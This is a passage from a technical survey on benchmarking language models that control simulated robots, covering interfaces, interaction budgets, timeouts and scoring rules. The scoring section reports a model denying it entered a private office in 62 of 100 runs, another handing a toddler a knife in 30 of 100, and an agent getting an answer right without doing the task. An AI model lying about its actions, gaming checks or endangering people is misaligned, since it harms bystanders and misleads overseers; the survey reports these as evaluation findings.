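| RoboLab, ten mostly simple one-armed tasks | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| RoboCasa, ten tasks π0.5 had trained on | 32% | 22% | 40% |
| RoboCasa, five new combinations of skills | 4% | 56% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 25 or 50 episodes, except the 15.7%, which *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* derives from published results. The VLA helped on the tasks it had been trained for, but Astra did better alone on the others, although the gaps were only three and five episodes.

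An average can also hide episodes that π0.5 completed alone but the pair failed. On the 75 RoboCasa episodes, π0.5 alone succeeded 17 times and the pair succeeded 29 times from the same starting states. But the pair failed all five of the episodes that π0.5 had completed on two tasks, washing lettuce and setting up a coffee mug. The two therefore shared at most 12 successes, so at least 17 of the pair's successes came from starting states where π0.5 had failed.

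Testing the components separately doesn't predict how they will work together. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) found more evidence of this by changing one component at a time in a system where a Gemini 2.5 model sent short instructions to a VLA. The largest Gemini model beats the smaller ones on standard tests of vision and language, but when all of them could reason before answering, it controlled the robot no better than they did. Among the VLAs, the one with extra training in the test simulator did worst, probably because it had become less responsive to changes in wording. Testing that VLA on its usual instructions might not have exposed the problem.

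A benchmark that includes a trained controller needs to test the model alone, the controller alone, and both together, all from the same starting states.

### Aids to perception

More visual information often doesn't help. For the arm, Berman and colleagues tried adding depth maps, which show how far away each part of the scene is, and coloured overlays that labelled the objects. Neither made much difference. For the four-legged robot, a depth heatmap over the camera image had little effect, though it slightly hurt the stronger models. Crosshairs in the middle of the image also had little effect.

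Two simpler aids worked much better. One was a cursor, a small red X that the model could move around the image from the gripper's camera. The model could query what object was under the X and how far away it was. Every model improved a lot with it. On a set of ten tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% (3 of 50 attempts) to 32% (16 of 50). The other was a "compass" that gave the walking robot's heading in degrees as text. It improved the score of every model and setting tested.

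The depth map shows distance across the whole scene in colours that the model has to interpret, whereas the cursor gives the distance to one chosen point. Berman and colleagues conclude that models mainly need help with orientation rather than another view of the scene. But the cursor also names the object, so its benefit may not come from distance alone.

The best observation channel also depends on the model. Replacing the forward camera with a view from behind and above the robot lowered Opus 4.6's navigation score by 3.6 points but raised Mythos Preview's by 10.7. Older Claude models controlled the arm better when they received another model's description of the scene instead of the image, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with the description. A benchmark that gives every model the same channel may therefore favour one generation of models over another.

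Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* that camera parameters mattered more than depth. These parameters describe each camera's position and lens, so an agent that spots the same point in two images can calculate the point's location. On 42 RoboDojo tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8 out of 100 with depth and camera parameters, 55.0 with camera parameters but no depth, and 31.3 with only plain images. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, scored 35.9, 31.4 and 9.1 in the same three conditions.

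Yuan and colleagues conclude from this that a strong model hardly needs depth, but the Astra comparison used only one episode per task. In their main results, with six episodes per task, Astra succeeded 52.4% of the time with depth and 46.7% without, so depth may still help a little.

### RoboColiseum and its removal tests

RoboColiseum is a simulated benchmark with four tracks: following instructions, spatial reasoning, general manipulation, and robustness to changed conditions. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) connected four models to it through the same harness, Agent2Act. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.3 out of 100, GPT-6 Astra 76.0, GPT-6.1 Sol 70.9 and Gemini 4 Argon 66.9. Argon ran with less reasoning than the others because its responses were too slow.

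All four models scored much higher on following instructions (86 to 99) than on manipulation (39 to 47), where the leading robot-trained systems scored 63 to 66. Degraded images affected some models much more than others, which the overall scores don't show. With missing frames, a partly covered lens or added noise, GPT-6.1 Sol's score for following instructions fell from 0.96 to 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 1, while Opus 5.5's fell from 0.97 to 0.76.

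Agent2Act gives the model a lot of help. Besides camera images and the robot's joint positions, the model can request depth readings with realistic noise. It also receives the gripper's dimensions, a record of its earlier decisions, and a comparison of each requested movement with the one the robot made. The model sets targets for the gripper, and the harness checks that the arm can reach them.

Huang and colleagues then tested GPT-6 Astra with parts of this set-up removed or changed. They ran ten object-picking tasks once per condition, except in the history test, which used four layouts of a task that involves putting a block into a box.

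| Condition | Successes | Decisions per episode | Movement steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9 of 10 | 16.7 | 118.8 |
| No comparison of requested and actual movement | 8 of 10 | 35.6 | 146.0 |
| No depth | 8 of 10 | 21.0 | 158.2 |
| No gripper dimensions or contact advice | 7 of 10 | 51.6 | 186.6 |
| Joint commands instead of gripper targets | 8 of 10 | about the same | 254.3 |
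| Full system, block task | 4 of 4 | 27.5 | 228.8 |
| No history, block task | 2 of 4 | 66.5 | 355.3 |

The success rates are weak evidence by themselves because losing one task in ten could easily be chance. The switch to joint commands shows how unstable they are, since Astra failed two tasks it had completed with gripper targets but completed the one it had failed.

The number of decisions is more informative. Without the movement comparison, Astra needed about twice as many decisions, even though it still had current images and joint readings. Without the gripper's dimensions, it needed three times as many, partly because it tended to keep the gripper at its initial angle even when grasps failed. Describing the gripper in writing takes a designer almost no effort, so leaving the description out makes little sense unless the test is about discovering how the body works.

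The history test has the clearest failures. In both failed episodes, Astra picked up the block and then kept repeating the same attempts to place it. Each failed episode took more than three hours, while each of the two successes took about an hour.

Recent history seems to matter more than a long history. When Berman and colleagues cut the history to the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve, only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. They kept the opening turns because models that lost the first turn forgot basic conventions and began to loop. Hu and colleagues likewise found little difference between giving the planner one earlier step and giving it the whole episode.

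### Minimal or rich interfaces

A minimal interface helps isolate the model's contribution to the score. If the harness finds the objects, plans the grasp and checks the result, a high score may mostly reflect the work of whoever built the harness. But if the interface is so minimal that every model fails, the benchmark can't rank them or show progress.

The case for a rich interface is that it resembles actual use. Berman and colleagues argue that testing a model in isolation will understate what it can do as part of a robot system, because anyone deploying it would realistically add a trained controller. This matters for safety, since a model that can barely move an arm by itself may still do a lot with a VLA. The argument is convincing for assessing risk or usefulness, but it doesn't justify crediting the whole result to the model, since MolmoAct would have done better on the familiar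 LIBERO tasks without a language model.

How much a rich interface adds depends on what it changes. Sharma and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, in November 2026. They ran the same 22 simulated tasks through two interfaces, five times each, with the same physics and the same software for moving the arm. The minimal interface provided colour and depth images, camera parameters and direct gripper commands. The rich one was *VIA*'s visual workspace. Scores are the percentage of subtasks completed:

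| Model | Minimal interface | Rich interface | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.8% | 43.6% | $33 minimal, $56 rich |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.3% | 49.8% | $14 minimal, $32 rich |

Astra led with both interfaces, and its 1.5-point gain is small enough to be chance. Misunderstanding the scene was the final obstacle in only 2 to 6% of attempted subtasks. More often, the models chose a poor way to handle an object or carried out a good one imprecisely. A better display helps somewhat with precision. After a near miss, Fable's next try succeeded 37% of the time with the rich interface and 27% with the minimal one.

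Changing the whole harness can have a far larger effect. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of RoboDojo episodes with the benchmark developers' harness and in 46.7% with one built by Yuan and colleagues. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next went from 0.8% to 25.0%. The new harness monitored each movement, stopped it if the arm stalled and reported how far the arm was from its target. But Yuan and colleagues also clarified some task instructions and allowed up to three hours per episode, so the harness may not account for the whole gain.

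To compare models, a designer could start with a minimal interface that still lets some of them succeed, then repeat some of the tasks with the controller and sensors that a deployed robot would have. EmbodiedLab's interface levels partly support this approach. Both runs need the same scenes, instructions and time limits. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from something other than the interface.

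## Setting the interaction budget

An interaction budget limits how much of something, such as time or steps, an agent may use in an episode. Yuan and colleagues, for example, allowed three hours per episode on RoboDojo. Every closed-loop benchmark needs a budget because a stuck agent may never stop by itself. The choice of limit can change which agent ranks first, and two benchmarks that both allow "50 steps" may limit quite different things.

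### What a budget can count

| Unit | What it limits | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Environment actions | Movements or operations that the simulator carries out | Thinking is free |
| Decisions | Occasions on which the agent looks at the result and chooses what to do next | One decision may command one movement or fifty |
| Model calls | Requests to the model | One decision may take several calls |
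| Tokens | The text and images that the model reads and writes | Models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens |
| Simulated time | Seconds that pass in the simulated world | It depends on whether the world waits while the model thinks |
| Wall-clock time | Real seconds, including thinking | It varies with the hardware and how busy the provider is |
| Money | The price of the whole attempt | Prices change |

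People often use "step" for both an action and a decision, but the number of each can differ severalfold. EmbodiedBench (Yang et al.) lets the model plan as many actions at once as it chooses. The model replans early only if the current plan fails or contains an invalid action. This saves model calls, but two agents that take the same number of actions can get very different amounts of feedback. With a limit of 30 actions, an agent that plans one action at a time makes 30 decisions, while one that plans five at a time makes six. In the RoboColiseum tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged about seven movement steps per decision.

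The budget's unit can also change which set-up looks better. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* compares different numbers of movements per decision on RoboDojo. With one movement per decision, the model succeeded 15.6% of the time and used 2.56 million tokens. With four, it succeeded 11.4% of the time and used 0.44 million. A benchmark that limits movements would favour the first set-up, but the second could make almost six attempts with the tokens the first uses for one. Letting the model choose between one and four movements gave the highest success rate, 20.0%, for 1.15 million tokens.

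The number of tokens doesn't determine the cost either. About 98% of the tokens in that study were input that the provider had already processed and stored, which is usually much cheaper than new text. The researchers estimated a cost of about one dollar per million tokens, but a model that wrote more and reread less would cost more for the same number of tokens.

### Counting rejected actions

An agent can use up its budget without moving anything, for example by writing commands that the software can't read. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, studied how much command format matters by offering models the same actions in two forms. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) presents each action as a named tool with fields to fill in, while a command-line interface (CLI) has the model type a command. The starting states and interaction budget were also the same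 for both.

On ALFWorld, the text version of the household tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 56.7% with typed commands and 20.1% with tools, and it used about 55,000 more tokens per task with tools. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it scored slightly higher with tools (64.4% against 59.5%) and used 35,000 fewer tokens. Token use can therefore differ greatly under the same interaction budget.

The benchmark software first decodes the model's reply into an action, then checks whether the action is allowed in the current state, and then carries it out. A reply can fail at any of these stages, and the designer has to decide which failures use up the budget. If only completed actions count, a model that keeps writing unreadable commands can go on forever. Counting every reply prevents this, but the benchmark then partly tests whether the model can master the format. Shi and colleagues found that a model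 often chose a valid action but expressed it wrongly. When they kept the chosen action fixed and let Gemini 2.5 Flash correct only the wording, its score rose in all six settings, by up to 9.0 points.

Separate limits on actions and replies solve this problem. A designer could allow 50 completed actions but end the episode after 150 replies of any kind. An agent that runs out of replies with 40 actions left has probably failed because of the format, whereas one that uses all 50 actions was at least able to act.

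### Resets, practice and computing power

Some of an agent's most valuable resources are not steps, and *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits several of them separately. The benchmark gives coding agents 1,156 simulated tasks on 47 robots. An agent can command the robot directly, write a program to control it or train a controller. Every task has a time limit and a token budget, and some also limit the robot's steps. The token budget is so high that no attempt reached it. The agent normally can't reset the scene, but nine of the 35 task groups allow between 3 and 50 resets.

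Resets raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate on 391 hard tasks from 28% to 53%. With resets, the agent could save the state of the simulator and return to it any number of times. Giving it the exact state of every object instead raised success only to 45%. Two-thirds of the successes with resets came in an episode that started from a saved state, so the agent could retry the hard part without repeating the rest.

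Some of that gain would come from any second try. To estimate how much, Wang and colleagues looked at 91 tasks that the agent had failed at a stage requiring precision. A repeat run without resets solved 19% of them, and a run with resets solved 36%. An extra reset helps more than an extra step because it undoes the agent's mistakes. On a physical robot, someone has to do each reset by hand.

The amount of practice allowed before the test is another kind of budget. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model gets five practice episodes per task with a simulated humanoid. It keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. A model that has practised can't be compared directly with one that has had no practice, even if both get the same number of steps in the scored episode.

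Computing power matters too. Wang and colleagues tested agents on two versions of a simulated soccer match. In one, the agents had a graphics processor, a library for training controllers and copies of the match to train on. They won 4 of 20 matches, all with controllers they had trained. In the other, without these resources, they won none of 20. The instructions also differed, so these resources may not explain the whole gap.

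### Episodes that the budget cuts off

In one furniture-assembly attempt from the same benchmark, GPT-6 Astra could turn its hex key only 120 degrees at a time. The first bolt took 40 minutes, and the second was still 3.7 mm short when the three-hour limit ended the attempt. This doesn't show whether the agent would have finished in four hours. In another attempt, the robot tipped over while setting a table, and more time would probably not have helped.

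A benchmark that reports only a success rate does not distinguish an attempt that reached the interaction limit from one that ended in a failure the agent could not undo. The first is better recorded as unfinished, because we know only that its solving time exceeds the limit. Statisticians call this a censored observation.

Counting timeouts separately from other failures shows how much a longer limit could help. If $s$ is the share of episodes solved within the limit and $c$ is the share still running at the limit, then the share that the agent would eventually solve lies between $s$ and $s + c$. For example, if 60 of 100 episodes succeed, 25 reach the limit and 15 end in a spill or a fall, an unlimited budget could raise the success rate to 85% at most. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* plots this upper bound next to the measured results.

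An episode can become impossible to complete before it runs out of steps. In one of that study's pouring tasks, the model knocked the cup over early, set it upright and kept pouring, although the spilled liquid could no longer be recovered. If such an episode runs until the limit, counting it as unfinished makes the upper bound too high.

### Success as a curve

Let $\tau$ be the step at which an agent solves a task, with $\tau = \infty$ if it never does. The success rate with a limit of $T$ steps estimates

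$$F(T) = P(\tau \le T).$$

As $T$ grows, $F(T)$ can only rise or stay level. A benchmark with a fixed limit reports one point on this curve.

An invented example shows why reporting success at a single step budget is not enough. Agent A works by trial and error and has a 10% chance of solving the task at each step, so its probability of success within $T$ steps is $F_A(T) = 1 - 0.9^T$. Agent B solves 75% of layouts within five steps and never solves the others.

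| Step limit | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 75% |
| 10 | 65% | 75% |
| 14 | 77% | 75% |
| 20 | 88% | 75% |

Agent B leads until step 13, after which A overtakes it. The benchmark would rank A first with a limit of 20 steps, as in the Lockbox experiments, but B first with a limit of 10. Both rankings are valid, because B is the better choice if each step takes a lot of time or money, and A is better if there is time to keep trying.

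The curve also shows that raising the limit from 10 to 20 increases agent A's success rate by 23 percentage points and adds an average of 2.3 steps per episode. The same change adds 2.5 steps per episode for agent B but doesn't improve its success rate, because all the extra steps are taken on layouts it can't solve.

Average solving times are even more misleading than success rates. Averaged over only the episodes it solved, agent A appears to need 4.6 steps with a limit of 10 and 7.2 steps with a limit of 20. Its true average is 10. A step limit removes slow episodes from the average, so the agent looks faster. A designer who wants one number for speed could report the median, the step by which the agent has solved half of all episodes. For A this is step 7 under either limit.

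Rankings also depend on the limit in practice. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. The tasks were programming, calling software tools, querying databases and crossing a grid in a simple game, so none involved a robot. They measured

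$$\text{Pass@}(K,T) = P(\text{at least one of } K \text{ attempts succeeds within } T \text{ turns}),$$

with $K$ fixed at 8 while $T$ varied. With plenty of turns, the trained models did clearly better than the originals. With few turns, the advantage shrank, and on some tasks it reversed. This wasn't simply because the tasks had become impossible. Zhu and colleagues worked out the highest score that each limit allowed, and the trained models showed no clear advantage even when both were well below it.

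They then compared individual actions in two of the environments. From the same ordinary situation, the trained model chose the better action less than half the time (46.8% in programming and 42.8% in the grid game). Right after a mistake, it chose the better action about two-thirds of the time. Training had mainly taught it to recover from errors, and recovery takes extra turns. Under a tight turn limit, the score therefore reflects little of the ability that a closed loop is meant to test.

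Pass@$(K,T)$ differs from the ordinary success rate. With eight attempts of five steps each, agent A from the example would solve 98.5% of tasks at least once. Agent B would still solve 75%, because it fails on the same layouts every time. A would therefore score well above B, even though only 41% of A's individual five-step attempts succeed.

### Ten times as many steps

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* measures part of this curve for a current model. GPT-6-Astra first ran with each benchmark's standard step limit. If it had neither succeeded nor failed irreversibly by then, the episode continued without a reset, up to a total of ten times the limit, so the model had to deal with anything it had knocked over. The researchers recorded the success rate at every multiple of the limit.

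On RoboDojo, success roughly tripled to 81.9%, and the model completed about three-quarters of the episodes that the standard limit had cut off. Success rose most on tasks requiring precision. Success more than doubled on Bench2Dex, a test of robot hands. On both benchmarks, the standard limit often interrupted an agent that was still making useful corrections.

Extra steps brought only a modest gain on LHPR-VLN, which involves long routes with several destinations. The model could lose track of its plan and wander for as long as the budget allowed. Successful recoveries usually involved a real change of approach. In one task, the model folded a pair of glasses only after approaching them from the side and testing its grip with a small lift.

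These results don't justify a tenfold limit for every benchmark. A score under the tenfold limit is not comparable with another system's score under the standard limit, since the other system might also improve with more time. Extended RoboDojo episodes also took more than three hours on average, and much of the added time went to difficult episodes that often failed anyway.

The step limit doesn't account for most of the time and tokens the model uses. RoboDojo's standard limits correspond to between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement, while the model spent an average of 55 minutes computing. Even on LIBERO-Long++, where it succeeded more than 97% of the time within the standard limit, each episode took nearly an hour and used about a million tokens.

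### Whether the world waits

Most simulators pause while the model generates a response. Berman and colleagues had to pause theirs for the balancing tests because, even without reasoning first, a model produced only 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, and balancing requires at least 200 times as many. Without the pause, the tests would mostly have shown that the models were slow.

The pause matters less for a robot arm bolted to a table, since the arm can simply hold still. It matters a great deal if something else in the scene is moving, cooking or filling up. There are three ways to handle thinking time:

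- The clock stops, so thinking is free.
- The clock keeps running, so ten seconds of thinking cost ten seconds in the simulated world.
- The clock advances by a fixed amount for every token that the model produces.

Stopping the simulator's clock while the model thinks gives repeatable results but removes the model's speed from the score. If the clock keeps running, the score depends on the hardware and the load on the provider's servers, so the same model could do worse when the servers are busy. The simulator must also keep calculating the physics while the model thinks. A token clock, which advances simulated time with each token the model generates, is repeatable and penalizes long reasoning, but it doesn't reflect the model's actual response time.

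*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* includes a prototype in which GPT-6-Astra controlled a two-armed robot in a simulated apartment with working appliances. The clock kept running while the model generated its next command, and the simulation continued under the previous one. The time the computer needed to simulate and draw the scene didn't count toward the clock.

In one episode, the robot was frying an egg. Once the egg had set, the model took eight seconds to decide, correctly, to turn off the burner. But the burner wasn't off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg had charred. The model spent most of that delay working out how to carry out its decision. If the environment had paused while the model was computing, the egg might not have charred.

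In another episode, the robot put milk in the fridge, then started carrying fruit to the table and left the door open for 465 seconds. The model's slow thinking kept the door open longer, but it would have forgotten the door in a paused world too. The running clock mainly made the mistake measurable. The study included only a few of these episodes, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

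Embodied First Exam has larger numbers. Its "Standard" setting pauses the world and its "Realtime" setting doesn't. On the 54 tasks with both settings, the three strongest agents solved:

| Agent | Paused clock | Running clock |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 4 |

Each agent made only one attempt per task and setting, so GPT-6 Astra's loss of six could be chance. Gemini's loss of ten is less likely to be. The ranking changed little, but the relative gap between GPT-6 Astra and the others grew much larger. Timing is essential in nearly all of these tasks, such as catching a ball, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary household tasks.

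A running clock also changed how the agents worked. In 61% of a sample of attempts with a paused clock, the agent sent a few movements, checked the result and chose the next ones. With a running clock, 97% of attempts used a program. In a badminton match, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to follow the shuttlecock and swing the racket, improved it during breaks in play and won 11–4. The two settings therefore partly test different skills, so a drop in score between them doesn't measure slowness alone.

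For some tasks that need a lot of computation to simulate, Wang and colleagues ran the simulation clock at a fraction of real speed, such as half. At half speed, the agent has twice as long to think per simulated second, so anyone who reports a "real-time" result should also state the clock speed.

### Telling the agent what remains

An agent that knows it has three actions left may take a risk it would otherwise avoid. The designer can say nothing about the limit, state it at the start, or give a running count. Embodied First Exam states its limits in the instructions.

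Whether the agent knows the step limit affects how the designer can measure the success curve. If the agent doesn't know the limit, its behaviour up to step 10 is the same whether the limit is 10 or 100, so the designer can get the whole curve from one long run by counting how many episodes had succeeded by each step. If the agent does know the limit, it may pace itself, so the designer needs a separate run for each limit because the early part of a long run no longer shows what the agent would do with a short budget.

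A model that is told how much of its budget it has used may still be unable to plan with that information. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, in four environments. Three of them, a box-pushing puzzle, a search task and a set of software repairs, limited what the model itself used, mostly tokens. In the fourth, a simulated warehouse, the model's actions used up money, weeks and storage space.

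The researchers first recorded complete episodes without a limit. They then went back to each turn, showed the model the history and its usage so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or say the task was impossible. Because the estimates were made afterwards, they did not add to the episode's usage.

In all four environments, all five models underestimated how much of the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In episodes that failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they usually recognized the failure only in the last fifth. Models that solved more tasks were only slightly better at judging whether they would succeed (a correlation of about 0.35).

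When Lin and colleagues stopped an episode as soon as the model declared the task impossible, they saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed episodes. The success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, since some of the stopped episodes would have succeeded. A benchmark that scores only success gives an agent no reason to stop early, even when a user paying for the tokens would want it to.

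Training can make agents less dependent on a particular turn limit. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of turns during training, and the resulting models did better under both short and long limits. This suggests that a model trained with one generous limit may be at a disadvantage on a benchmark with a tight one, for reasons that have little to do with the task.

### Choosing and reporting a limit

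A designer could set the limit as follows:

1. Decide what the limit represents. If a user would be waiting, use wall-clock time. If each movement risks damage, use actions. If the only purpose is to stop endless episodes, use whichever unit is easiest to count and set it high.
2. Find the shortest solution to each layout with a solver or a skilled person. A limit below that length makes the layout impossible. EmbodiedEval's limit of about twice the expert average is one precedent.
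3. Run a pilot with a very long limit, a few layouts and at least one strong and one weak model. Plot success against steps for each model.
4. Set the main limit where the curves have mostly levelled off. If that would cost too much, choose a lower limit and say that the curves were still rising.
5. Add ceilings on replies, tokens and time as a safeguard, high enough that agents rarely reach them. If one model keeps hitting the token ceiling, the benchmark is limiting tokens for that model and actions for the others.
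6. Write down whether rejected actions count, how many resets and practice episodes the agent gets, what it knows about the limit, and whether the clock stops while it thinks. Keep all of this the same for every model.
7. Fix the limit before the main runs. Otherwise it is easy to pick, even by accident, the one that favours a preferred model.
8. Publish the success rate at several limits, such as half, one and two times the main one. For every episode, record the step at which it ended and the reason: success, a failure that the agent could not undo, the agent giving up, a particular ceiling, or a technical fault.
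9. Report tokens, time and money for all episodes, including the failures, and list any preparation separately. An average over successes alone leaves out the episodes that cost the most.

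## Scoring an episode and choosing a comparison

When an episode ends, a program or a person decides whether it succeeded. In simulation, a program usually compares the final state of the world with a list of conditions. *PRISM* (Lim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for 300 household tasks in five simulated apartments. An agent succeeds if it reaches the goal state within the step budget, however it gets there.

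A submitted answer is a better test when the goal is to find something out, such as the stiffness of a metal strip. But an agent can get the answer right without doing the task, as happened in the house-tour test, so EmbodiedLab also requires genuine instrument readings.

Human judges are useful for outcomes that are hard to define in code, such as whether a T-shirt has been properly unfolded. The robotics company XDOF uses them in Ember-0, a test of 16 tasks on physical two-armed robots. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), XDOF runs each task 30 times, and people label the sub-steps, missed grasps and collisions. But judges may disagree about a half-unfolded shirt, and a judge who knows which model controls the robot may score a favourite more generously.

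The agent's own report can't replace any of these tests. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) tested Claude models controlling a simulated robot in six everyday scenarios. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers chose scenarios to bring out failures, so this rate is not an estimate of how often models lie in ordinary use.

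### Success that comes undone, and stopping too early

The designer also has to decide when the goal must hold. Here is how three possible rules would judge four attempts to put milk in the fridge:

| What the agent does | Goal met at any step | Goal met at the end | Agent stops with the goal met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the milk in and stops | Success | Success | Success |
| Puts it in, takes it out again and stops | Success | Failure | Failure |
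| Puts it in but never stops, so the budget runs out | Success | Success | Failure |
| Stops with the milk still on the counter | Failure | Failure | Failure |

EmbodiedEval uses the first rule, which is simple but gives full credit to an agent that reaches the goal by luck. For navigation, *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommended the third rule, which gives the agent a "done" action and counts only its position when it takes that action. Otherwise the score doesn't show whether the agent detected that it had arrived.

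Researchers can also report two of these rates together. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) defines the "oracle success rate" as the share of episodes in which the agent came close enough to the goal at any step. If this is much higher than the ordinary success rate, the agent is getting close enough to its goals but often fails to stop there.

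Stopping too early is common. In *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents*, Wang and Li (2026) tested 15 models on 588 tabletop and indoor episodes, giving them text descriptions of the visible objects instead of images. Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Plus completed about 75% of the subgoals on the tabletop tasks but often stopped before finishing the rest, so they succeeded in only 21% and 24% of episodes. GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem and reached the step limit in 53% of its tabletop episodes. Its success rate was 23%, so success rates alone would not distinguish these two problems.

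A physical success can also be brief, for example if a box falls off a shelf when the robot lets go. A designer can avoid counting this as a success by requiring the box to rest on the shelf with the robot's hands away from it.

### Side effects

A final-state test checks only the conditions it lists. If the only condition is that the milk is in the fridge, an agent can break a glass on the way and still get full marks. Some side effects are much worse. In the simulations by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The models nearly always behaved well when the researchers described the same situations in text, so a written test would have missed this behavior.

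One remedy is to count a run as successful only if it causes no damage, as EmbodiedLab does when it fails a run that leaves parts out of place. Another is to count collisions, spills and other damage separately, which Anderson and colleagues suggest for navigation. Separate counts keep more information because they distinguish a robot that pours coffee but spills some from one that never lifts the kettle. But they are too lenient for dangerous behavior, because the agent could still rank first on its success rate.

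### Partial credit and milestones

Partial credit gives an agent some score for an unfinished task. The simplest version is the share of goal conditions that hold at the end, but this can reward doing nothing. One example Wang and Li use to explain their method is putting a red pen in a pencil case and leaving the case closed. If the case starts closed, one of the two conditions already holds, so an idle agent would score 50%. An agent that opened the case, as the task requires, would drop to zero until it put the pen in.

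Ordered milestones avoid this problem. For the pencil case, they could be opening it, putting the pen in and closing it, with each counting only after the one before. EmbodiedLab's six milestones work this way. Ordered milestones rely on there being one sensible order, so they can penalize an agent that completes the task another way.

Partial credit also changes the gaps between models. On the tabletop tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 78% of episodes, more than 50 points ahead of the two Qwen models. Its lead in completed subgoals could be at most about 25 points, because the Qwen models completed 75% of them. When every model fails, however, only partial credit can separate them.

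Neither measure shows why an agent failed. To investigate this, Lim and colleagues sort tasks by the ability they require. For example, explicit instructions test whether the agent can find and use objects, while a remark such as "I'm tired" tests whether it can work out what someone wants. On the explicit tasks, success averaged 86% when everything was in one room and 67% when the agent had to go between rooms. This suggests a weakness in memory or navigation, although multi-room tasks may also be harder in other ways.

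### Success weighted by path length

A robot that walks through every room before finding the fridge has succeeded, but not efficiently. Anderson and colleagues proposed a measure that takes this into account, success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i S_i \min\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of episodes, and $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route from the start to the goal. This route goes around walls, so it can be much longer than the straight-line distance. $p_i$ is the distance the agent travelled.

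Here are three invented episodes:

| Episode | Success | Shortest route | Distance travelled | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 10 m | 10 m | 10/10 = 1.0 |
| 2 | Yes | 6 m | 15 m | 6/15 = 0.4 |
| 3 | No | 8 m | 9 m | 0 |

The SPL is (1.0 + 0.4 + 0)/3 = 0.47, while the success rate is 67%. Reporting both makes sense because different agents can have the same SPL. An agent that takes the shortest route when it succeeds but fails half the time has an SPL of 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary.

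SPL also has known faults. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that turning in place does not lower the score and that short routes leave less room for error. A two-metre detour lowers a successful episode's score from 1 to 0.5 on a two-metre route, but only to 0.91 on a 20-metre route. An SPL from a benchmark with small apartments is therefore not comparable with one from a benchmark with large houses. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that the shortest route is not always the fastest, because a robot may have to slow down for tight turns, and proposes weighting success by time instead. For a language model, the designer would then have to decide whether to count thinking time, which can last minutes and does not affect SPL.

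Wang and Li use a similar measure for tasks that involve more than walking, comparing the number of actions the agent took with the shortest sequence found by a solver that knows the whole scene. This weighting can reverse a ranking. On the indoor tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro (57% against 42%), but Gemini had the higher weighted score (0.37 against 0.31) because it took far fewer actions. An agent that has to search for a hidden object can't reliably match a solver that knows where the object is, so even an excellent searcher would score below 1.

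### A worked example: AA-Robotics-Sim

AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, which Artificial Analysis released on November 25, 2026, combines strict success tests with partial credit. Language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. They do this through coding agents, so they can write and run programs as well as send commands. There are ten tasks:

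| Task | What counts as full success |
|---|---|
| Toy piano | The last key presses match the given melody |
| Chess | The board shows checkmate in one move, and the hand is open |
| Abacus | The abacus shows the correct sum |
| Box to shelf | The box rests on the right shelf, hands away |
| Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack, hands away |
| Laundry | Every piece is in the drum of the washing machine |
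| Conveyor | The part is fully seated on a cart, and the hand is open |
| Pour-over coffee | At least 150 ml goes through the dripper, with at most 5% spilled |
| Watering plants | Every pot gets at least 60 ml, with at most 20% spilled |
| Navigation | The robot walks to the goal without moving any packages |

These rules cover several of the awkward cases. Requiring an open hand stops a model from getting credit for a part it is still holding in place, and the spill limits include one kind of side effect in the score. The piano rule covers only the last key presses, so a model can still succeed if it makes a mistake and starts the melody again.

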